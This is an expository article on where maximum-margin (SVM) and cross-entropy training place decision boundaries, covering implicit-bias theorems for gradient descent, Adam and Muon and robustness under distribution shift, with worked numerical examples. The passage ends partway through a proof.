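# Maximum-margin and cross-entropy training compared: where each puts the decision boundary and how it fares when inputs shift

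## Decision boundaries, margins and shifts in the input distribution

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam". In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule from labelled examples, usually by adjusting numbers called weights until a penalty called the loss is small on those examples. Maximum-margin and cross-entropy training are two ways of doing this. Maximum-margin methods, of which the support vector machine (SVM) is the best known, choose the rule that keeps the training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Cross-entropy training chooses weights that give the correct labels a high probability, and it is the default for neural networks.

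Two classifiers can both fit a training set without error and still disagree about inputs outside it. The disagreement starts to matter when the inputs change after training, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or spammers change their wording. Such a change is called distribution shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, writes it as p_train ≠ p_test, meaning that the inputs, the labels or the relation between them follow a different distribution in use than in training.

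### Two margins

The simplest classifier is a linear one. In the notation of Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, it has a weight vector w and an offset b, and it assigns an input x to class +1 or class −1 by the rule

sign(w·x + b).

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where w·x + b equals zero. It is a point when the inputs have one dimension, a line when they have two, and a flat surface called a hyperplane when they have more. Data are linearly separable when some such boundary puts every training example on its correct side. If one such boundary exists, there are usually infinitely many.

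People use the word "margin" for two different quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up. The score margin of an example with label y is y(w·x + b), the label times the raw output. It is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The geometric margin is the distance from the example to the boundary,

|w·x + b| / ||w||,

where ||w|| is the length of the weight vector. The geometric margin of a whole dataset is the smallest of these distances. Multiply w and b by 100 and every score margin grows a hundredfold, while the boundary and all the distances stay exactly where they were.

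Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement, and all training examples of class −1 are at 0 and all those of class +1 are at 10. Boundaries at 1 and 5 both have zero training error, but their geometric margins are 1 and 5 respectively. If a recalibrated instrument adds 2 to every reading, the classes move to 2 and 12. The boundary at 1 then misclassifies all of class −1, while the boundary at 5 still classifies every example correctly.

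However, the classes are only 10 units apart, so moving the boundary away from one class brings it closer to the other. If readings fell by 6 instead, the upper class would land at 4, on the wrong side of the boundary at 5 but on the right side of the boundary at 1. The midpoint is the choice when the direction of the shift is unknown.

### The support vector machine

The hard-margin SVM picks the widest geometric margin by solving this problem:

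minimise ||w||² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The 1 is a convention. Rescaling w and b doesn't move the boundary, so one can always choose the scale at which the nearest examples have a score margin of exactly 1. At that scale their distance to the boundary is 1/||w||, so the shortest weight vector gives the widest margin. In the example, the shortest weights that satisfy the constraints are w = 1 and b = −1 for a boundary at 1, and w = 0.2 and b = −1 for a boundary at 5. The squared lengths are 1 and 0.04, so the SVM boundary is the one at 5. On a line, the solution always lies halfway between the closest pair of examples from opposite classes, as *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) notes.

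The hard-margin boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples at a score margin of exactly 1. Retraining without the other examples gives the same boundary. A single unusual example can therefore move the boundary a long way. For example, if ten examples of one class are at 0 and ten of the other are at 10, the boundary is at 5. Adding an example of the lower class at 8 leaves the data separable but moves the boundary to 9, one unit from the nearest example on each side.

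The soft-margin SVM tolerates such strays at a price. It minimises

½||w||² + μ Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)),

where μ sets the price of a violation. The second term is the hinge loss: zero for an example whose score margin is at least 1, and rising in a straight line below that. With μ = 0.05 the boundary in the example stays at 5 and the stray at 8 counts as an error. As μ grows without limit on separable data, the hard-margin solution returns. A kernel SVM applies the same method after a nonlinear transformation of the inputs, so that a flat boundary in the new space can be a curved one in the old.

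### Hinge loss and logistic loss

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two classes and the standard conversion of scores into probabilities, it becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the example's score margin. The slopes below give the change in loss per unit of score margin.

| Score margin | Hinge loss | Hinge slope | Logistic loss | Logistic slope |
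|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 1.313 | −0.731 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 below, 0 above | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 |

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The slope of the loss therefore measures how strongly an example influences the weights. Under the hinge loss, an example at a score margin of 5 has no influence. Under the logistic loss, it has about 1 per cent of the influence of an example at −1, and this influence keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Bandeira and colleagues conclude that every training example has some influence on a logistic classifier, including those far from the boundary.

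On separable data, no finite set of weights minimises the logistic loss, because once all the examples are on the correct side, scaling up the weights and bias together always lowers it. A very low loss also gives little information about where the boundary is. With w = 100 and b = −100, the boundary is at 1, the score margins are 100 and 900, and the logistic loss is below 10⁻⁴³ for each example. The SVM's solution, with its boundary at 5, has a higher logistic loss of 0.313 for each example.

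The hinge loss alone does not favour the boundary at 5 either, since it is already zero for the boundary at 1 with w = 1 and b = −1. The SVM prefers 5 because of the ||w||² term. Plain cross-entropy training has no such term, so the training algorithm determines which of the perfect boundaries is chosen. This preference is called implicit bias. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers, the implicit bias of gradient descent is towards a maximum-margin boundary.

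### Three ways for inputs to shift

Textbooks usually classify shifts by which probabilities change. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged. For questions about margins, it is more useful to classify shifts by where the inputs move.

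Inputs may shift by a short distance because of sensor noise or a slight change in lighting. An attacker can also cause such a shift by constructing an adversarial example, an input altered imperceptibly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The geometric margin is relevant to these shifts because it is the shortest distance from a training example to the boundary.

Inputs may also move in a direction that did not vary in training. If the example had a second measurement that was always 0 in training, the classes would sit at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the boundary x₁ = 5 and the tilted boundary x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 would both classify every training example correctly. If the second measurement then rose to 2, only the tilted boundary would misclassify the lower class. Images have many such directions. One explanation of adversarial examples, which *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable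 Accurate Classifiers* (2023) reviews, is that the attacker pushes an image at right angles to the surface on which natural images lie, into a region that no training data could have come from.

If the training data never covered a region, the correct labels there must be assumed, because the data cannot show whether the relation between input and label is the same there as elsewhere. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves that the usual measure of a change in that relation is ill-defined in this case. Keeping the old labels is reasonable when a photograph gains some invisible noise, but less obviously right when a patient's blood test returns a value that nobody in the training data had.

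In other cases the inputs look ordinary but a correlation changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A shortcut feature predicts the label in training but not after the shift, while a stable feature predicts it in both. A common example, also used in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background and fails when a cow stands on sand. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. An image of a lesion without ink is ordinary and need not lie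 near the edge of the training data.

The cow on sand can still count as a covariate shift, because the correct label for the whole picture is "cow" both before and after the shift. Only the correlation between background and label has changed. Knowing that a shift is a covariate shift is therefore not enough to tell whether a wide margin should help.

### What test accuracy cannot see

The standard check on a classifier is its accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution. On the line, those examples lie at 0 and 10, just like the training data. The classifiers with boundaries at 1 and 5 disagree only about inputs between those points, so both score 100 per cent, however many examples are tested. In general, the accuracies of two classifiers can differ by no more than the probability of the region where they disagree. If that region has zero probability under the training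 distribution, their test accuracies are equal, even if they would perform differently on shifted inputs that fall there.

Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, found that all the test images in several standard datasets fall outside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that contains every training image. For CIFAR-10, a common collection of small photographs, the test images' distances from the hull ranged from 1 to 27 per cent of its diameter. An ordinary test set therefore tests the decision boundary somewhat outside this hull, but only in the directions in which ordinary images lie.

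D'Amour and colleagues showed that predictors with indistinguishable error on the training distribution can perform very differently when the inputs shift. In a mathematical model of wide neural networks, they compared such predictors, which differed only in their random initial weights. A small shift of the inputs, chosen to increase one predictor's error, roughly tripled that error and barely changed the error of the others. They also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from the genetic data of a mostly British population. All did about equally well on British test data, but their ranking there barely predicted their ranking on people outside that group (a rank correlation of 0.135).

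Choosing a model by held-out accuracy can even lead to a worse one. *PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) describes a detector of faked images. The versions with the best validation accuracy fell by 9.58 points, to 88.85 per cent, on a separate partition of the same image collection. A version that averaged the weights from the end of training ranked last in validation but reached 94.76 per cent on that partition, so choosing by validation accuracy would have led to 2.1 times as many errors. Neither D'Amour and colleagues nor the work on faked images compared margins, so these results leave open whether the better model had a wider margin.

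### The claim about cross-entropy

The case against cross-entropy grew out of research on adversarial examples. Researchers had noticed that SVMs with a common type of kernel were about as accurate on adversarial inputs as on normal ones, while neural networks were not, and they attributed this to the networks being too close to linear. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, objected that SVMs and neural networks also differ in how they are trained. They wrote that a network's boundary ends up "extremely close to the training points even after the training is complete", and they blamed the combination of cross-entropy and gradient descent. More recently, Spratling and Schütt (2025), in *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss*, noted that networks trained with cross-entropy struggle with robustness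 and proposed a margin loss instead.

A network's margin can be measured in two places. The input margin is the distance from a raw input to the decision boundary, which is curved in input space. The feature margin is measured at the last layer, usually a linear classifier, and is the distance from the input's features (the numbers the earlier layers compute from it) to that layer's boundary. A result about one margin does not necessarily hold for the other.

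What critics of cross-entropy assert comes in two parts, which can be true or false independently:

- Cross-entropy training leaves the decision boundary close to the training data, closer than it needs to be.
- Maximising the margin leaves room that is useful when inputs shift.

The usual argument for a large margin is that when new samples "fluctuate slightly near the boundary" (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026), fewer of them cross it if it is further away. This argument covers small displacements, but not a change in an input that was constant during training, or a cow photographed on sand. Researchers can determine whether cross-entropy has put a given classifier's boundary close to the data by measuring distances on the training set, but no such measurement can show whether a larger margin would help, because that depends on the direction in which the inputs shift.

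## How gradient descent on cross-entropy places the boundary

For linear classifiers on separable data, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy turns the boundary towards that of the hard-margin SVM, although this takes a long time. The result is nearly the opposite of one of the two main objections to cross-entropy, that it leaves the boundary closer to the training data than necessary.

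### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns classifiers without an offset, whose boundary passes through the origin. To shorten the formulas, multiply every input by its label, so that xₙ now stands for yₙxₙ and a correct classification always means w·xₙ > 0. Start from any weights and take steps of a fixed, sufficiently small size. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the hard-margin SVM solution, the shortest vector with w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every example, and log is the natural logarithm. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The first term outgrows it, so the direction of w(t) converges to the direction of ŵ, and the direction alone fixes the boundary. (An offset enters as one more weight, on an extra input that always equals 1, and this can change the limit somewhat.)

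The proof first shows that the gradient of the loss is never zero, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. Take any vector w* that separates the data. Its dot product with the gradient is a sum with one term per example, and each term is the slope of the loss, which is negative, times w*·xₙ, which is positive. Every term is therefore negative, so neither the sum nor the gradient can be zero. But gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient of a smooth loss towards zero. The gradient can approach zero without reaching it only if the weights grow without limit, and the score margin of every example grows with them.

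At a large score margin m, the logistic loss and the size of its slope are both almost exactly e^(−m). Each example xₙ therefore pulls the weights in its own direction with strength e^(−w·xₙ). If one example has half the score margin of another, it pulls about 7 times as hard when the margins are 2 and 4, and about 22,000 times as hard once the weights have grown enough to make them 10 and 20. As the weights keep growing, only the examples closest to the boundary end up moving them.

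From then on, every update is a sum of the closest examples with positive coefficients. These updates eventually dwarf the starting weights, so the limiting direction must be such a sum too. Rescale it until the closest examples have a score margin of exactly 1, and the result is

ŵ = Σ αₙxₙ, where αₙ ≥ 0 if ŵ·xₙ = 1 and αₙ = 0 if ŵ·xₙ > 1.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions of the hard-margin SVM. The SVM problem is convex, so a vector that satisfies them solves it.

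Logarithmic growth makes the change in w at each step match the size of the gradient. If w is about ŵ log t, the closest examples have score margins of about log t, so their contributions to the gradient scale as e^(−log t) = 1/t. The growth of ŵ log t per step is also proportional to 1/t. This sketch assumes that the direction of w has a limit; the full proof establishes that and bounds the remaining terms. With more than two classes, the same argument shows that cross-entropy training leads to the solution of a multi-class SVM, up to scale.

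### How slowly the margin grows

The remainder ρ(t) need not shrink. It matters less over time only because ŵ log t grows, and log t grows very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the training loss falls as 1/t, while the gap between the current geometric margin and the largest possible one falls only as 1/log t. They also constructed a dataset on which the margin converges this slowly, so no proof could establish a faster rate in general.

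The earlier case with a single measurement illustrates these rates. It has one example of class −1 at 0 and one of class +1 at 10. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and minimizes the summed logistic loss with a step size of 0.05. The SVM boundary is at 5, and the offset does not change the limit in this case.

| Steps | Training loss | 1/log t | Boundary | Distance still to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
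| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.145 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.072 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.036 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

Increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million divides the loss by a thousand but only halves the bound on the gap. Each halving requires squaring the number of steps, so the next one comes at a trillion steps.

A bad starting point makes convergence far slower. With the earlier weights w = 100 and b = −100, the boundary starts at 1. The theorem still guarantees that gradient descent will eventually move it to 5, but the gradient from the closest example is so small that moving the boundary from 1 to just 2 would take more than 10⁸⁸ steps.

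For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent on cross-entropy would reach the maximum-margin boundary given unlimited training. An SVM solver computes this boundary directly, while an actual run of gradient descent stops before reaching it. Zero training error and a tiny loss don't show that the run has come close.

The loss on held-out data is a poor guide too. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, training makes the model more confident in that mistake as the weights grow, and the validation loss rises without limit. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. Stopping when the validation loss began to rise would have given them a worse classifier. The theorem does not cover such a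 network, though, and they did not report its input margins, so a growing margin is only a plausible explanation for the improvement.

Gradient descent closes the gap faster with larger steps. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, divided each step by the size of the gradient to compensate for the gradient shrinking during training. For the exponential loss e^(−m), the gap then shrinks as log t/√t. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand to a million steps cuts the bound by a factor of about 16, instead of 2 without this rescaling.

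Most examples also get a reasonable margin long before the smallest margin approaches its maximum. In *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, Shamir (2020) scaled the inputs to length at most 1 and let γ be a margin that some classifier achieves on all of them. He studied the exponential loss under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. He proved that after time T, at least a fraction 1 − (γ²T)^(−α) of the examples have a margin above (1 − α)γ/2, for any α between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, T = 10⁶ and α = ½, at least 99 per cent of the examples are more than 0.025 from the boundary. With 1,000 examples and the same γ and α, the guarantee covers all of them only once T exceeds 10⁸.

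This is enough for good accuracy on new data from the same separable distribution, which was Shamir's question. It gives weaker support to the claim about cross-entropy, because ten examples in a thousand may still be very close to the boundary, and a small shift could move similar inputs across it.

### Loss tails and weight penalties

The proof relies on the exponential tail of the logistic loss. If the slope of the loss instead shrank as a power of the score margin m, say as 1/m², the loss would be four times as steep for an example with half the margin of another, however large the weights grew, so distant examples would never stop influencing the boundary. Nacson and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power, but not for losses with polynomial tails. This difference can matter when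 some examples are weighted more heavily than others. Within the family they analysed, exponential tails give the fastest convergence at a fixed step size.

The hinge loss without its ||w||² term does even worse, because gradient descent stops once every score margin reaches 1, at a boundary that depends on the initial weights.

Adding a penalty to the logistic loss, as practitioners often do under the name of weight decay, has a less obvious effect. With a penalty of (λ/2)||w||² and the loss averaged over N examples, the gradient vanishes where

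λw = (1/N) Σ xₙ/(1 + e^(mₙ)),

with mₙ = w·xₙ. Every example appears in this sum. At a score margin of 5 its coefficient is about one fortieth of the coefficient at a score margin of 1, which is small but not zero, and enough distant examples can add up. As λ shrinks towards zero the weights and score margins grow, the closest examples take over, and the solution turns towards the maximum-margin direction. With any fixed λ above zero, Soudry and colleagues note, the solution is generally not a maximum-margin one. The same penalty that makes the hinge loss into an SVM thus keeps logistic regression away from the SVM's boundary.

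Stopping early acts much like such a penalty. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent from zero after t steps of size η with the penalised solution at λ = 1/(ηt). The two weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. The match is rough, because turning a boundary by 45 degrees is a large change. On separable data, though, the angle shrinks to zero as training continues and the penalty vanishes.

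### Optimisers that maximise other margins

Few people train neural networks with plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common alternative, scales the step for each weight separately. If we ignore its running averages, Adam moves weight j in proportion to gⱼ/(|gⱼ| + ε), where gⱼ is that weight's gradient and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. While the gradients are much larger than ε, every weight moves by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Soudry and colleagues had earlier noticed that Adam had not reached the Euclidean maximum-margin boundary on a small dataset after two million passes through it. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that without ε, Adam converges instead to the classifier with the largest max-norm margin, which is the smallest score margin divided by the largest absolute weight.

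This quantity is also a distance to the boundary, but measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the input coordinates. With one training example at (3, 1) labelled +1 and another at (−3, −1) labelled −1, gradient descent tends towards the boundary 3x₁ + x₂ = 0, and Adam without ε tends towards x₁ + x₂ = 0.

| Boundary | Straight-line distance | Summed absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 3.16 | 3.33 |
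| x₁ + x₂ = 0 | 2.83 | 4.00 |

Each boundary has the widest possible margin by one measure but not by the other, so whether cross-entropy gives a wide margin depends on which measure is used.

In practice ε is small but not zero, and this changes the limit back to the Euclidean one. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the step is about gⱼ/ε, which is ordinary gradient descent with a larger step size. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out when this happens. If the step size falls as 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log(1/ε))². For the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, that expression is only about 340. But by then the weight vector is long and already nearly optimal for the max-norm margin, and turning it takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. If the step size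 falls as 1/t, the wait is exponential in a power of 1/ε. A training run of ordinary length may therefore never come near the Euclidean limit.

These results are for Adam computing its gradient on the whole training set at every step, and batch size can change where it converges. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean maximum margin instead, and finds that in general the norm that defines the margin depends on the data.

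Similar results exist for Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Ideally, Muon keeps the gradient matrix's singular directions and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. Fan and colleagues proved in 2025 that this maximises a margin relative to the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the weight matrix. Real implementations approximate this step with a few rounds of a polynomial formula and a stabilising constant like Adam's ε. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that, for linear classifiers, the approximate version maximises the same Euclidean margin as gradient descent. The formula approximately multiplies very small gradients by a constant, so late in training Muon's steps are nearly gradient steps.

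Their simplest illustration has a single training example, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The Euclidean solution keeps this 2:1 ratio in its diagonal weights, while the spectral solution makes them equal. With the stabilising constant removed and one round of the cubic version of the formula, the ratio settles at about 1.57, which maximises neither margin, so removing the constant alone does not produce the spectral solution.

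The theorem's relevance to real training runs is doubtful. For the logistic loss without momentum, it requires a step size of at most 4ε/(R²u), where R is the length of the longest example and u is the largest factor by which the polynomial formula can stretch a singular value. With the default settings of five rounds and ε = 10⁻⁷, u is at least 485, so for examples of length 1 the step size must be below about 10⁻⁹, far smaller than practitioners use. As with Adam, actual runs may also end long before they approach the limit.

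Neither of these margins is always better. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, studied matrix-valued data in which each example contains a class signal plus its own pattern, which a classifier can use to memorise a wrong label. In a simulation with 100 examples and a 45 per cent chance of a flipped label, they changed only how these patterns were arranged. The idealised spectral method classified new examples almost perfectly when the patterns shared a direction, while gradient descent did little better than guessing. Gradient descent was much better when the patterns pointed in many different directions. They also proved that a single spectral step can fit all the training labels and generalise well, while further training towards the maximum margin makes the classifier substantially worse.

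### Deep networks

The theorem has to be stated differently for a deep network, because the network's score is not a linear function of its weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, considered networks in which multiplying all the weights θ by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed number L. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, have this property if they lack bias terms and skip connections, and L is then the number of layers. To compare networks whose weights differ in size, Lyu and Li divided the smallest score margin by ||θ||^L, which gives the normalised margin.

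They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Any limit of the weights' direction satisfies the KKT conditions of the problem

minimise ½||θ||² subject to yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) ≥ 1 for every example,

where Φ(θ; x) is the network's output. This looks like the SVM problem with a network in place of w·x. For ReLU networks the proof covers gradient flow; for ordinary gradient descent it requires smoother units.

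The margin grows slowly here as well. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a constant step size, its normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the step size as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, by which time the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Longer training also moved the decision boundary farther from both the training and test images. This is direct evidence that cross-entropy does not fix the boundary in place, at least for the networks they tried.

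However, the KKT conditions guarantee less for networks than for SVMs. The network problem is not convex, so a point can satisfy the conditions without being a solution. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that gradient flow reaches a global optimum on a fully connected linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear units. For a two-layer ReLU network, they constructed a dataset on which gradient flow from a random start has a fixed positive probability of ending at a point that is not even a local optimum. In their example, one unit's weights grow forever while another's never change, so the second unit's share of the weights vanishes. Shorter weight vectors that satisfy the same constraints exist arbitrarily close to the limit.

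The architecture can also change which margin the network maximises. In his survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) describes linear networks whose layers, apart from the last, connect each unit to only one unit in the next. Gradient flow on these networks favours classifiers that rely on few inputs, although the networks can represent the same boundaries as a fully connected linear network. He also reports that the starting weights can still determine which margin is favoured when the loss is as low as 10⁻¹⁰. He considered the implicit bias of networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, poorly understood.

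The network problem keeps the weights short for a given score margin, which does not necessarily put the boundary far from the inputs. For fully connected ReLU networks the normalised margin is a lower bound on the input margin, but a bound of 0.0012 guarantees very little robustness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, identified settings in which every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions has a small input margin, even though other networks classify the same training data correctly and robustly. The bias towards a large normalised margin therefore leads to non-robust networks in these settings. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) obtains a related result that holds for any number of units, so making the network wider does not help.

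The original theorem carries over best to the last layer. If the earlier layers stopped changing and their features were separable, the last layer would be a linear classifier trained on fixed inputs, and it would converge to the SVM on those features. Li, Ding and Gao (2018), in *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with networks that had only two features in the last hidden layer, so they could draw the boundaries. On two digits from MNIST and two classes from CIFAR-10, the direction of the network's boundary was close to that of a linear SVM trained on the same features. Their proof is weaker evidence than these plots because it treats the features as fixed while training is still changing them. The result is about the feature margin, not the input margin.

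### When the classes overlap

Often no flat boundary separates the training data, because labels are noisy or the classes really do overlap. Scaling up the weights then raises the loss on the misclassified examples, and the logistic loss ordinarily has a finite minimum. Every example contributes to it: the pulls xₙ/(1 + e^(mₙ)) have to cancel exactly. In the soft-margin SVM, by contrast, the solution is

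w = μ Σ xₙ,

where the sum runs over the examples with a score margin below 1, plus a share of those exactly at 1. Removing a correctly classified example with a score margin of 3 leaves the SVM boundary where it was and moves the logistic boundary a little.

Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds of class +1 is a linear function of the input. If this is true, this dependence on every example does no harm under covariate shift, because the same weights are correct wherever the inputs lie, and logistic regression finds them with enough varied data. If the assumption is false, logistic regression finds a compromise that fits best where training inputs were common and may fit badly when the inputs shift.

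Suppose inputs below 5 belong to class +1 with probability 0.2, and inputs above 5 with probability 0.8. A boundary at 5 is the best choice for every distribution of inputs. But the logistic model is wrong, because it assumes log-odds that are linear in the input, and the true log-odds jump at 5. Let the training inputs lie at 4, 6 and 20, in varying proportions, with enough data to make sampling noise negligible. The SVM has a negligible weight penalty.

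| Training inputs at 4, 6 and 20 | Logistic boundary | SVM boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, none | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| One third each | 5.6 | 12 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 1.8 | None: every input goes to class +1 |

In the last row, both methods put inputs at 4 in the less likely class. If every input in use were at 4, both methods would be wrong 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a boundary at 5. The relation between input and label is the same in every row, and only the mix of inputs differs.

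Ignoring well-classified examples does not protect the SVM here, because a fifth of the inputs at 20 carry the label −1, and a misclassified example counts as inside the margin however far away it is. A steep score would give these examples a very large loss, so both methods flatten it. The correctly labelled inputs at 20 still push slightly against this flattening under the logistic loss, but under the hinge loss they have no effect once their score margin exceeds 1, which is why the SVM does worse in the second row. If the distant inputs had all been labelled correctly, the SVM could have ignored them, and its boundary would have stayed at 5.

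Overlapping classes can also produce separable training data. When there are at least as many dimensions as examples, a linear classifier can usually fit every label, including the noisy ones, and gradient descent then moves toward the maximum-margin boundary for those labels. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues analysed this case for normally distributed inputs and labels generated by a logistic model. If training continues forever, the expected logistic loss on new data grows without limit and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by a fixed amount. If training stops at a well-chosen time, both the loss and the probabilities approach the best possible values as the number of examples grows.

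Their result on classification errors applies to any classifier that fits all the training labels, including the hard-margin SVM. In a broad class of these problems, every such classifier has an excess error of at least a constant divided by √(log n), where n is the number of examples. Halving that bound requires increasing the number of examples from n to n⁴, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error. When labels are noisy, stopping a run before it reaches its widest margin can therefore produce a better classifier.

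The good stopping time in these proofs depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the result shows what careful tuning could achieve but does not give a rule for when to stop. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues point out that one of their guarantees still holds when the logistic model is wrong, but it then covers only the logistic loss, not the classification error. That guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution.

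## Why the boundary can still lie close to the training data

For a classifier with an offset b, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies to extended inputs, each with a constant 1 appended so that b becomes one more weight. Translated back to the original inputs, the limit of gradient descent on cross-entropy solves

minimise ||w||² + b² subject to yₙ(w·xₙ + b) ≥ 1 for every example n.

The SVM has the same constraints but minimises ||w||² alone, which leaves b unpenalised. Soudry and colleagues mentioned this difference in passing, and Nar and colleagues based their argument against cross-entropy on it.

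### What a penalty on the offset does

If the training data are one example of class +1 at (1, 21) and one of class −1 at (1, 19), the SVM puts the boundary at a height of 20, with b = −20. When b² is included in the quantity being minimized, this offset adds 400. The first coordinate is 1 in both examples, just like the appended 1, so w₁ and b affect the scores only through their sum. That sum has to be −20, and w₁² + b² is smallest when each is −10, which gives 200 instead of 400.

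| | SVM | Cross-entropy limit |
|---|---|---|
| w | (0, 1) | (−10, 1) |
| b | −20 | −10 |
| \|\|w\|\|² | 1 | 101 |
| \|\|w\|\|² + b² | 401 | 201 |
| Boundary | x₂ = 20 | x₂ = 10x₁ + 10 |
| Geometric margin | 1 | 1/√101, about 0.1 |

Both boundaries cross the line x₁ = 1, which holds all the data, at x₂ = 20, so they leave equal room along that line. The tilted boundary is closer to the data only because it also depends on the first coordinate, which never varied in the data. Moving the first coordinate of (1, 21) from 1 to 1.1 gives a score of −11 + 21 − 10 = 0, which puts the point on the tilted boundary. The SVM's score does not depend on the first coordinate.

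The slow convergence described earlier does not keep real training runs away from this limit. Every gradient step changes w₁ and b by the same amount, because both multiply an input equal to 1. If they start at zero, they stay equal, and both examples are then classified correctly only if w₁/w₂ is between −10.5 and −9.5. The boundary is therefore already tilted when training error first reaches zero, and its margin never exceeds 0.1. The same argument applies to any loss that depends on the input only through the score, including the hinge loss without its penalty, and to Adam, since w₁ and b always have identical gradients.

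### The bound and where it comes from

Theorem 1 of Nar and colleagues covers the general case. Let xᵢ be the examples of class +1 and zⱼ those of class −1. Suppose there are directions rₖ, of length 1 and at right angles to each other, in which the data never vary: rₖ·xᵢ = rₖ·zⱼ = Δₖ for all examples. Let w and B be the weights and offset of the cross-entropy limit, scaled so that the smallest value of w·xᵢ − w·zⱼ is 2, and let γ be the geometric margin of the SVM. Then the cross-entropy boundary has a geometric margin of at most

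1/√(1/γ² + B² Σ Δₖ²).

In the example, the only constant direction is (1, 0), with Δ = 1, γ = 1 and B = −10, so the bound is 1/√101 and the classifier attains it.

The proof starts from the optimality conditions. Setting the derivatives with respect to w and b to zero gives

w = Σ μᵢxᵢ − Σ νⱼzⱼ and B = Σ μᵢ − Σ νⱼ,

where the multipliers μᵢ and νⱼ are zero or positive. Now take the dot product of w with rₖ. Every example contributes the same Δₖ, so

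w·rₖ = Δₖ(Σ μᵢ − Σ νⱼ) = BΔₖ.

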